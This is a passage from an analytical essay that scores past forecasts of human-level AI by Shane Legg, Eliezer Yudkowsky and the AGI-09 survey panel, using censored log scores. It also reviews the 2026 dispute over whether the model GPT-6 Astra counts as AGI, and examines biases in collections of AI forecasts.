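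Astra came out two months after Wiblin recorded his episode, so some of his evidence may be out of date. According to the AGI Society's page, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which all test practical computer work. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It beat the earlier model on Agents' Last Exam by 5.2%, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), which puts its score somewhere between 62% and 65%. The models still failed many tasks, but without human scores for comparison, we can't tell whether an ordinary professional would do better.

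AI has also been weak at research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study was small and used models older than Astra, and its judges had already written their own answers. Most people can't write a good research paper either, so this failure counts against full AGI, but very little against a machine that is meant to match an ordinary person.

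Physical work matters to only some of the forecasts. Legg's current definitions cover only cognitive tasks. Kurzweil's claim that an AI will do everything any human being can do by 2029 seems to include cooking, nursing and plumbing. One of the older tests in the AGI Society's comparison, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. OpenAI says Astra leads in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which involves physical work.

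### The dispute of September 2026

People were saying that AGI had arrived well before Astra. Early in the year, the investment firm Sequoia Capital called AI agents "functionally AGI", and a comment in *Nature* argued that machines already had general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's own. *Well, That Happened Fast*, by treeofwoe, quotes both. The *Nature* comment started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

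In March, Huang first said that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, noted that no one could agree on what the term meant. Huang's standard was modest. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he was thinking of an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring and said he was "basically 70 to 80% there".

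By September Brockman had changed his mind. He ended the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). He was giving a personal opinion, and the company was not officially calling the model AGI (Horne 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Three days later, on 6 September, Huang posted that AGI had arrived. This was his second such announcement of the year, and he now had a different reason for it (TechSpot 2026).

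Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reported that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Astra had been trained on Nvidia's chips. Both objections to Huang's post are fair, but they don't settle whether AGI has arrived, because someone with a financial incentive can still be right, and ARC Prize had published detailed evidence three days before.

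ARC Prize itself called Astra a step change but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of games can't establish that. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't raising the standard after seeing the result.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That call is compatible with Brockman's opinion, because someone who thinks a system is close to human ability has more reason to be careful with it.

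The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion but thought his claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* measures Astra against criteria the firm had published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra clearly builds tools, since it wrote its own software while playing the ARC games. It learns within a session but loses what it learned when the session ends, and Forrester considered its collaboration weak. The firm still counted this as AGI because the first of its four stages requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision, which few of the early forecasters would have called human-level.

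Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but in reply to Huang he referred to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two men had agreed that a machine should manage eight of the ten, some of which are extremely hard, such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester is right that this is a much higher standard than ordinary human ability. But Marcus had published the tasks long before Astra existed. He chose the harder of two standards he already had, which is a milder fault than inventing a new one.

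### Legg's prediction about sceptics

Marcus and others are now denying that human-level AI has arrived, as Legg predicted sceptics would. Their denials are hardly evidence that it has arrived, because sceptics would also deny it if it had not.

Suppose there is a 95% chance of prominent denials if human-level AI has arrived and a 100% chance if it hasn't. Seeing denials then multiplies the odds of arrival by 0.95, a very slight reduction. Announcements are also weak evidence. Huang made one in March, before Astra existed, so his second is little evidence that Astra changed anything.

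Legg's remark was probably a perceptive joke, but it rules out the easiest way to check his forecast, which is to wait until informed people agree. If experts still disagree in 2030, his supporters can say that he expected this, and his critics can say that human-level AI has not arrived. The better test is to look at the reasons people give. Sceptics offer evidence when they name an ordinary task that Astra fails, but not when they say only that machines cannot really think.

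### Choosing a definition after seeing the systems

Suppose that five reasonable definitions of human-level AI are met in 2024, 2026, 2028, 2031 and 2035. A forecaster who named any year from 2022 to 2037 could then choose a definition that puts the forecast within two years of the truth. A critic could choose a different definition and make most of the same forecasts look bad. Choosing the definition after the forecast therefore favors whoever chooses it, which is usually the forecaster.

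Legg's "minimal AGI" is open to this suspicion. He described it sixteen years after his forecast, when chatbots could already do many ordinary tasks, and he predicted it for 2028, the year he had been naming since 2009. Frontier Voices already applies the term to the original forecast, saying that in 2009 he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, although his post used neither that term nor those odds.

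How much the change could have helped him depends on what he originally meant. He now expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, in 2031 to 2034. If he originally meant something closer to full AGI, his forecast for it has slipped by several years, even though his stated date is the same. If he meant minimal AGI all along, he has kept closely to his forecast.

Legg's old distribution doesn't show whether he meant minimal or full AGI. If we update the fitted curve only on the fact that human-level AI had not arrived by December 2025, the even-odds date moves to about September 2030, which is later than his date for minimal AGI and earlier than his dates for full AGI.

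There are two good reasons not to accuse him of choosing a convenient definition. First, he hasn't used it to claim success. With a loose definition, he could have announced in December 2025 that his point forecast had come true on time, but he said minimal AGI was probably about two years away. Second, his test is harder than the word "minimal" suggests. Experts with full access must spend months looking for a weak point and fail to find one, and plenty of people would call a machine human-level long before then.

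Legg's definition is a fair way to grade what he said in 2025, because he set it out before the event. What he said in 2009 should be graded by his own phrase, "roughly human level", even though it is vague. On that phrase, the evidence is nearly balanced. Astra is well above most people in mathematics and at learning unfamiliar games, but below them at remembering what it learned last week and probably at finishing a messy job without supervision. Someone who could not form new memories would struggle to hold almost any job, so "not yet" seems slightly the better answer, but a reasonable grader could decide otherwise.

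The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Milestone | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test of five minutes | Reached | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in 2025 |
| Turing test under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Not reached | No sign that a machine has passed; the bet runs to the end of 2029 |
| "Roughly human level AGI" (Legg, 2009) | Disputed | Legg named no test, and Astra is far above people at some things and below them at others |
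| Minimal AGI (Legg, 2025) | Not reached | Astra is less than three months old, too new for a search lasting many months, and already has known weak points |
| Full AGI (Legg, 2025) | Not reached | Exceptional results in mathematics do not cover the whole range of human thinking |
| AGI under OpenAI's charter | Disputed | Brockman thinks it is here; Astra fails many tests of practical work |
| First-stage AGI (Forrester, 2025) | Reached, by Forrester's own scoring | It requires only supervised work within one domain |
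| AGI as ARC Prize defines it | Not reached | ARC Prize declined to claim it, and its games cover only a narrow range of skills |
| AGI matching a well-educated adult (Marcus and others, 2025) | Not reached | Long-term memory is one of the ten abilities, and Astra does not keep what it learns |
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Not reached | The question was still open in July 2026, and one system must do all four tasks |
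| Metaculus's "general AI" | Not reached | The same system must also assemble a model car |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Not reached | It requires top-tenth performance in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| An AI that does everything people can (Kurzweil) | Not reached | It includes physical work |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Not reached | No system far exceeds the best people in practically every field |
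| Singularity | Not reached | AI now speeds up AI research, but people still direct it and no runaway has followed |

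## Scoring a forecast before its event is settled

People still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, so nobody can yet mark Legg's forecast right or wrong. But his distribution gave odds on whether it would arrive by the end of 2026, and statisticians have rules for scoring such odds. Medical researchers need these rules because some patients are still alive when a study ends, and weather services need them because most rivers do not flood in the week after a forecast.

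### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry. A perfect score is zero. Anyone who gave no chance to what happened scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. The forecasting site Metaculus uses this score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

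The main reason to use it is that it rewards honesty. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Her expected score depends on what she says:

- If she says 70%: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61
- If she says 90%: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76
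- If she says 50%: ln 0.5 = −0.69

Scoring a forecaster by the probability she gave to the actual outcome would be simpler than using the log score, but it would reward exaggeration. If she believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, she expects 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) compared the two rules on 10,000 simulated product failures in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who was too confident and expected failures too soon beat one who had the right distribution. Under the log score, the forecaster with the right distribution won.

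The log score gives no credit for a near miss. As *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains, it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Point forecasts such as Legg's old forecast of 2025 are awkward to score this way because a single year doesn't specify a probability. A grader shouldn't assume that Legg was certain, which would give him a score of minus infinity for an arrival on 1 January 2026.

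### When the event has not happened yet

A forecast is "censored" if the grader knows only that the event had not happened by a certain date. The log score then takes one of two forms:

- If the event has happened: the log of the probability given to the year it happened
- If it has not: the log of all the probability left for later dates, including "never"

Taggart and his co-authors work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where the second case is common. They looked at 665 occasions when the Bureau forecast river heights for the following week. On more than 81% of them, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within that week.

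Scoring only the events that have already happened gives misleading results. In the simulation, about 21% of the products had failed after four months. When Taggart and colleagues scored only those, using another standard rule, the forecaster who expected failures too soon again beat the one with the right distribution. Graders of old AI forecasts make a similar mistake if they look only at dates that have passed. Until human-level AI arrives, every one of those dates is a miss, while forecasts of later years are not scored at all.

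Some scores designed for censored data also reward dishonest forecasts. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that the censored log score is proper and that several popular alternatives are not. With one of these alternatives, a forecaster can put all the leftover probability on the last moment before the grading date. This doesn't hurt her score if the event has not happened, and improves it if it has. Under the censored log score, she would be penalized heavily if the event had not happened, because she left no probability for later dates.

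The proof requires the grading date to be independent of when the event happens. This condition could easily fail for AI forecasts, because people tend to check old predictions when a new system is in the news. A grader who always checks just before a breakthrough will record "not yet" and reward the people who expected it much later. Choosing a date in advance, such as the end of a calendar year, avoids most of the problem.

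Human-level AI might never arrive, but if the grading date is fixed, "never" can count as later than 2026. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found that the censored log score can stop rewarding honesty when some events never happen. But this failure also requires a chance that the grading date never comes, which a fixed date rules out.

Even then, the score rewards honesty only about what happens up to the grading date. Two forecasters might agree on every year through 2026 and each leave a 50% chance for later. If one puts that 50% in the 2030s and the other in the 2300s, they get the same score. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that the score can't distinguish forecasts that differ only over the period not yet observed.

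For this reason, nobody can properly score a forecast's mean date before the event is settled. The two forecasters above have very different means, although they agree about everything that has happened so far. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can fairly judge a mean from censored results, though rules can fairly judge medians and other percentiles. They also note that no rule can elicit an honest mode, even with complete results. Legg published a mode and a mean, so a grader has to reconstruct his whole probability distribution before scoring it.

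### Three forecasts at the end of 2026

A grader can score the curve fitted to Legg's 2009 forecast as it is. The answers from the 2009 survey of people at the AGI-09 conference can also be scored, but the grader first has to fill in probabilities for the years between the dates they gave. Yudkowsky's 2001 range can't be scored until someone assigns it a probability.

In a mailing-list message from October 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the years from 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". In another message that month, he described a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell "below 5% at 2005 and 2020". The natural reading is that he gave at most a 5% chance to the years after 2020. Defenders who took the range for a 70% interval therefore understated his confidence.

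| Forecast | Probability left after 2026 | Score if not by the end of 2026 | Probability given to 2026 | Score if it arrived in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 panel, 2009 | 0.780 | −0.25 | 0.020 | −3.91 |
| Legg, interview of 2011 | 0.536 | −0.62 | 0.038 | −3.27 |
| Legg, fitted curve of 2009 | 0.496 | −0.70 | 0.069 | −2.67 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 0.050 at most | −3.00 or worse | 0.0032 | −5.74 |

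The panel's median answers in the AI Impacts summary were a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between them adds two percentage points a year, so it gives a 22% chance by the end of 2026 and a 78% chance that the event has not happened by then.

Legg's fitted curve starts in January 2010 and has its median 16.9 years later, just before the end of 2026, so slightly less than half of the probability remains after that year. The interview row uses the wider curve implied by his 2011 answers.

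Yudkowsky's last two figures depend on how he would have spread the 5% he left for the years after 2020. If he had put all of it in 2026, he would score −3.00 for an arrival that year and beat the panel. He would have needed more than two-fifths of it in 2026 to beat the panel, which makes no sense for a curve that peaked around 2009. A log-normal curve starting in October 2001, with 5% before 2005 and 5% after 2020, leaves 1.6% after 2026 and gives 2026 about 0.3%. On that curve, his score for "not yet" is −4.1.

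Yudkowsky therefore comes last whether or not human-level AI arrived in 2026. Legg comes first if it did, and the panel comes first otherwise.

Only differences between scores in the same column are meaningful. Legg's −2.67 is low because any single year has a small probability, and it would be lower still if the grader asked for the month. It doesn't mean that an arrival in 2026 would count against his forecast more than no arrival would.

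A difference in log scores shows how strongly the result favours one forecast over another. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, that outcome was about 1.6 times as likely on the panel's forecast as on Legg's (0.780 / 0.496 = 1.57). Someone who had trusted the two equally should then put about 61% of their trust in the panel. If it arrived in 2026, the ratio is about 3.5 in Legg's favour, and they should put about 78% of their trust in him. Neither result would be decisive. The case against Yudkowsky's range is much stronger, because "not yet" was at least ten times as likely on Legg's curve as on Yudkowsky's.

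Legg stands to gain more from an arrival than he stands to lose from "not yet", and this matters if a grader can't decide. An arrival in 2026 puts him 1.24 ahead of the panel, while "not yet" puts him 0.45 behind. A grader who averaged the two results would favour Legg after giving the arrival more than about a 27% weight:

0.45 / (0.45 + 1.24) = 0.27

The evidence for and against "roughly human level" seems close to balanced, so this method ranks Legg ahead even if "not yet" is slightly the better answer. Some people will reject the averaging because the disagreement is partly about what a word means rather than an unknown fact. They would have to choose one column and accept its ranking.

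### Assumptions behind the table

The most important assumption, that all three forecasts concern the same event, is not strictly true. The AGI-09 panel forecast when a machine would pass a Turing test. According to AI Impacts, some participants asked which version the question meant, and the researchers encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through trickery. If a grader accepts the five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, the panel's event has already happened. The panel's score would be −3.91, since the straight line also gives 2% to 2025, but comparing that with Legg's score for human-level AI would make little sense.

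Yudkowsky forecast the Singularity, so the arrival of human-level AI in 2026 would not resolve his forecast. Only the "not yet" column applies to it, and the argument about Astra doesn't affect his grade.

The panel's row also combines the median answers to separate questions, so it may not match the distribution any one person held. The straight line is also a guess, but it makes little difference. A log-normal curve through the same two dates puts 77% of the probability after 2026 and about 2.2% in 2026 itself.

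Using the interview version of Legg's forecast narrows the gap between him and the panel in both columns but doesn't change the order. If a grader decides that human-level AI arrived in 2025, the result also changes little, because Legg's fitted curve gave that year almost the same probability as 2026.

### Why "not yet" favours late forecasts

Until an event happens, the forecaster who gave it the least probability of happening by now has the best score. Someone who said in 2001 that machines would never match people has a perfect score of zero for every year so far, and will keep it until human-level AI arrives, when the score becomes minus infinity.

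At the end of 2020, Legg and the panel had almost equal scores, with 89% and 90% of their probability still on later years. Legg's score has fallen further behind the panel's each year since, because he gave human-level AI a higher probability of arriving in those years. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, his score will be −1.31 and the panel's will be −0.36.

The panel would immediately lose this lead if the event happened in any year up to and including 2035, even if the panel had led until then. Legg's fitted curve gives each of those years more than 2%, while the panel's line gives each exactly 2%.

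The 1997 survey of Go programmers and players is a similar case. At the end of 2015, someone grading its forecasts only on the fact that the predicted event had not happened yet would have given the highest marks to the people who named the most distant years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than three months later.

The choice of grading date can also reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasts without any such surprise. In a simulation by Taggart and colleagues, one forecaster had good information but always expected failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. Under one standard scoring rule, the first did better when the grading date was six months away and the second did better at twelve. The researchers don't treat either result as a mistake, since the first forecaster was more useful to someone who had to decide within six months.

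### What one event can show about calibration

If Astra was the first human-level AI, it arrived at about the 48th percentile of Legg's fitted curve. That would be very little evidence that the curve was well calibrated. Rindt and colleagues define calibration over many cases. The event should fall within the first 10% of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time, within the first 20% a fifth of the time, and so on. A well-calibrated forecaster's events are therefore just as likely to land near the 8th percentile as near the 48th. Landing in the middle shows that the median was accurate this time, but a curve that was far too wide or far too narrow could have had the same median.

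A single hit inside an interval also proves little. Suppose one forecaster's 90% intervals contain the answer 90% of the time and another's contain it only 70% of the time. One hit favours the first forecaster by just 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, while one miss favours the second by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3 to 1. A miss is therefore stronger evidence than a hit, though still weak on its own.

With twenty separate events the difference becomes much clearer, because the overconfident forecaster would get eighteen or more hits only about 4% of the time. Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for comparing statistical models. They also stress that a proper score favors the true probabilities on average, not in every case. Even if Legg's curve had been exactly right in 2009, the panel would have had about a 50% chance of beating him at the end of 2026.

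Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem. The twenty-one people in the AGI-09 survey all forecast the same event, so their answers aren't twenty-one independent tests. A better test of calibration would use one person's probabilities for many unrelated events. Legg gave no probabilities for his predictions about supercomputers and proto-AGI, so they can be used to judge his accuracy but not his calibration.

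Yudkowsky put 95% on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 and about 90% on a Singularity between 2005 and 2020, and he missed both. If the two forecasts were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss both only about once in two hundred tries (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). But they were clearly related, since he expected technology in general to advance very quickly, so the chance could be as high as one in twenty. The misses are reasonable evidence that he was overconfident in his early twenties, but much weaker evidence about his later forecasts.

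"Looks well calibrated" can therefore mean only that what has happened so far would not have surprised the forecaster. Legg passes this test because he thought there was about an even chance that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2026. The panel also passes, since it put that chance at 78%. But a forecaster who gave human-level AI a 5% chance by 2100 would pass too, so this test can rule out a bad forecast but can't identify a good one.

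### Marking Legg wrong because 2018 passed

The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI archives failed AI predictions. It includes Legg's 2011 forecast, with a "predicted arrival" of 2018 and the status "closed". Although the entry includes the fact that he gave a distribution, the forecast is marked incorrect because the early part of that distribution passed without human-level AI.

The entry is wrong to count Legg's forecast as wrong. In the interview it cites, Legg gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2018, which left a 90% chance that it would not, and it didn't. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain is likewise not wrong just because the day stays dry. Legg's log score for this result is ln 0.9 = −0.11, close to the perfect score of 0.

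The entry also attributes to Legg a sentence giving a mode of "around 2025" and "significant mass" around 2018. The interview does not contain that sentence, and his full answer to the question was "2018, 2028, 2050".

Applied consistently, this method would penalize forecasters for admitting uncertainty. Widening a distribution usually moves its early end closer to the present, so the forecast counts as failed sooner. The AGI-09 panel's forecast would have failed in 2020, when its 10% date passed, while a forecast that named only 2028, with no range, would not have failed yet.

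The archive does not use the method consistently either. It gives Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast a predicted arrival of 2010, one of the years he considered most likely, rather than 2005, the start of his range. Treating Legg the same way would have meant using 2025. Jonkers and colleagues insist that any adjustment for censoring must be fixed separately from the forecasts being scored, and their experiments show that rankings can reverse when it isn't. Picking a different part of the distribution for each person creates the same problem. The verdict on Yudkowsky is still correct, because his whole range has passed.

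Legg clearly doesn't regard his own forecast as closed, since he was still giving even odds for 2028 when The Decoder reported his views.

His forecast would already have a poor score by 2040 if nothing had happened, so his defenders would make the opposite mistake if they said he can't be wrong until 2050, his 90% year. The censored score avoids both mistakes because it uses the same grading date for everyone and counts all the probability on each side of that date.

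### Pauses and conditional forecasts

Legg's forecast assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene. When a forecast's condition fails, graders normally cancel the forecast instead of marking it right or wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work because of safety concerns, so someone defending a forecast that missed its date might argue that it should be cancelled too.

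Cancelling forecasts because of such pauses would bias the results. Laboratories pause when their systems are capable enough to worry them, which is more likely if human-level AI is close. Early forecasts would therefore drop out just when they had the best chance of coming true. Cancelling forecasts would also violate the censored score's condition that the date grading stops must not depend on how near the event is.

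The forecasters' own words give little support for cancelling their forecasts. Yudkowsky was unusually strict about this in October 2001. He allowed for a nuclear war or a "Butlerian Jihad", the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, but said that regulation and a shortage of capital would not count. A voluntary pause of a few weeks is nothing like a nuclear war. If there were no organised effort to bring about the Singularity, he would extend his range only to 2025, and he wrote, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." The extended range has now passed too.

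A long pause imposed by governments would arguably break the looser condition in Legg's 2011 interview, which included favourable politics, but short pauses make little difference to the score. Suppose short pauses had delayed the whole field by six months by the end of 2026. A sympathetic grader could then score Legg as if it were still the middle of that year, which would raise the probability left on his fitted curve from 0.496 to 0.530 and his score from −0.70 to −0.63, still behind the panel's.

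Pauses could affect the grade more by hiding an arrival. Grading a forecast "not yet" presumes people would know if the event had happened, but a laboratory might build a human-level AI and decide not to release it. Legg forecast when such a machine would exist, not when the public could use it. If one turned out to have existed in 2026, a grader would have to move Legg's score to the other column of the table, and Legg would overtake the panel.

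## What surveys and collections of forecasts show

People quote Legg's forecast today partly because its date is close to the present. If dozens of other forecasts from the same years have been largely forgotten, one good date among them may only be luck. Surveys help because researchers record every answer, including those nobody would later want to quote. Collections of published forecasts help less because their compilers can miss the forgotten ones.

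### The surveys

Ben Goertzel, whose own ten-year forecast ran out in 2016, ran a survey at the AGI-09 conference with Baum and Ted Goertzel (Baum, *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, 2010). The 21 respondents were much less optimistic than he was, with a median date of 2040 for a machine that passes the Turing test.

Eleven of the 21 were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others worked at companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts thinks people who attend such a conference are probably much more optimistic about human-level AI than other experts. If so, 2040 was early for the field in 2009, though later than Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Legg expected.

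The participants gave years for a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance, plus a "best estimate". The 50% date is that best estimate, which most of them seem to have understood as the year with even odds. One participant apparently meant something else by it, so the panel's 50% date is slightly less reliable than the other four.

Baum and his colleagues also asked the participants to imagine that the field received $100 billion, or $1 billion on some forms because of a typing error. Their forecasts changed by only a few years. If human-level AI arrives long before 2040, the panel can't attribute its error to unexpected investment, because it had considered large sums and expected them to make little difference.

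The participants disagreed about the order in which machines would pass a third-grade test, pass the Turing test and do Nobel-quality science. They agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before these. Their disagreement looks reasonable now that AI has proved famous theorems while still failing at some ordinary office work.

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2011 survey had a later median, 2050, but nearly half of those polled at AGI-11 that year expected human-level AI before 2030. LessWrong's early surveys asked readers about the Singularity, so their answers are comparable with Vinge's and Yudkowsky's dates but not with Legg's.

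Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 reached further outside the community. Its dates almost matched those of the AGI-09 panel, and both put even odds at 2040. This suggests that the panel's dates did not just reflect enthusiasm among attendees at one conference. But Müller and Bostrom also surveyed people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, so the two samples were not fully independent.

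There is a much older comparison with researchers who had no connection to the community. Muehlhauser describes a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, the earliest he knew of. They estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Time from 1972 | Latest year | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
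| More than 50 years | No limit | 42% |

About 59% of respondents therefore wrongly expected such computers by 2022. The early AI risk community was not unusual in naming dates that came too soon. But the field as a whole was not wildly optimistic in 1972, since the largest group of respondents chose the longest wait the survey offered and has not yet been proved wrong.

Compared with these surveys, Legg's forecast looks early but not eccentric. His even-odds date, about the end of 2026, was roughly thirteen years before the AGI-09 median and more than twenty years before the median in the Future of Humanity Institute's survey. But a date in the 2020s was quite ordinary among the people at AGI-11. Anyone who credits Legg with unusual insight has to explain why the others there who expected human-level AI before 2030 should not get the same credit.

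### Turning 95 forecasts into 95 dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the largest collection of the period, the Singularity Institute's database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

The forecasts came in different forms, so Armstrong went through the list and reduced each one to a single year:

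- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- For a forecast that mentioned only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he took the stated date without adjusting it.

These rules are sensible, but they can change a forecast substantially. Vinge's interval of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, a year he never singled out, and Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 becomes 2012, although he thought 2008 to 2010 most likely. If Bostrom's case for superintelligence by 2033 counts as a forecast, it becomes a forecast of human-level AI in 2033, even though he expected human-level AI to come first.

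Armstrong had to use his judgement to turn phrases such as "within thirty years" into dates. For a claim made in 1993, that phrase gives 2023 if it names a deadline and 2008, the midpoint, if it describes a range, so his reading could change the date by fifteen years. Armstrong and Sotala published their spreadsheet and invited readers to work out their own dates.

Their best-known result is that people tend to predict human-level AI is about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). If forecasts were spread evenly over the next fifty years, only 20% would fall in a ten-year window.

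Armstrong and Sotala treat the expert figure as weak evidence of a real preference, which seems right. They mention the cynical explanation that a forecast of about twenty years makes the forecaster's work sound important, but nobody can prove it wrong during the forecaster's current career. The data can't show whether this is the true reason, because someone who honestly believes that a few large problems remain might also predict twenty years.

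They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The theory fit the data poorly. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

People who habitually predicted human-level AI in "about twenty years" would, between 1996 and 2012, have named years from about 2012 to 2037. If human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, some of them will look excellent, even though people who followed the same habit in 1970 were badly wrong. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021 was 25 years ahead in 1996. Legg's forecast of 2025 was 26 years ahead when he first adopted it and 16 years ahead in December 2009.

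### Experts, non-experts and failures

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had been no better than non-experts at predicting AI. The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and both groups tended to place AI's arrival the same number of years ahead.

The comparison has a serious flaw because the two groups were apparently not experts and non-experts. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* explains that Armstrong and Sotala seem to have mistakenly used a spreadsheet column that recorded whether each prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or some other argument. Sotala suggested that this must have happened.

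The spreadsheet lists Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber in both the "expert" and non-expert groups. Moravec, for example, would have been classed as an expert for a forecast he gave as an opinion, but as a non-expert for one he calculated. Since the groups include some of the same people, it is not surprising that their forecasts were similar.

The correction removes the evidence that experts did no better, but it doesn't show that they did better. The 34% and 39% still support the claim that people often choose dates about twenty years away, because that claim doesn't depend on who the experts were.

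The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed the same pattern in how far ahead they placed AI. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer forecasts shared the faults of the old ones. But 15 is a small number, and a forecast could be on the failed list only if its date had passed, which excluded cautious forecasts such as 2050. Most of the failed forecasts also dated from before the 1980s or 1990s. The similarity is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show that a forecast made in 2009 was as bad as one made in 1965.

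Duplicates also make the sample smaller than it looks. Good, a mathematician who wrote about machines that could design better machines, shows how one person can help to create a pattern:

| Year of forecast | Good's central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1970 | 1994 | 24 |

Muehlhauser quotes all three forecasts. They concern slightly different machines, from a "really useful artificial brain" to an "ultraintelligent machine", but all three fall within the popular window. If a collection counts them separately, three of its entries reflect one man's tendency to choose dates in that window.

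### How few groups made the forecasts

Muehlhauser studied 65 individual forecasts from the collection and asked who had made them. He found that about 70% came from three sources:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from the close group of futurists around the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists.
- 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

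That leaves 19 others. (Muehlhauser's page gives 29, which would make the total 75.)

The 18 futurists read one another's work, so those who named similar years may have been repeating one argument, as Bostrom repeated Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Their forecasts together are stronger evidence than a single forecast, but much weaker evidence than 18 separate investigations would be.

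Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, a historian and a neurobiologist, as well as Legg. Kruel asked them all roughly the same questions, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the interviews as a survey. That seems better than mixing them with forecasts that people chose to publish, because even interviewees who would never have written an essay about AI timelines had to answer or decline.

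How the collection was compiled may also have biased it. Contractors for the Singularity Institute put it together, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong. People tend to find the forecasts their own circle discusses, and Muehlhauser suspected that people from the machine-learning community might have produced quite a different list.

He found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, the two decades before the futurists appeared. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of a brain. Muehlhauser read the histories as showing that most AI researchers had learned from the failures of the 1960s and stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Researchers who gave no date aren't in the collection, so the saying that AI has "always" been twenty years away describes only those who were willing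 to name a year, and for long periods hardly anyone was.

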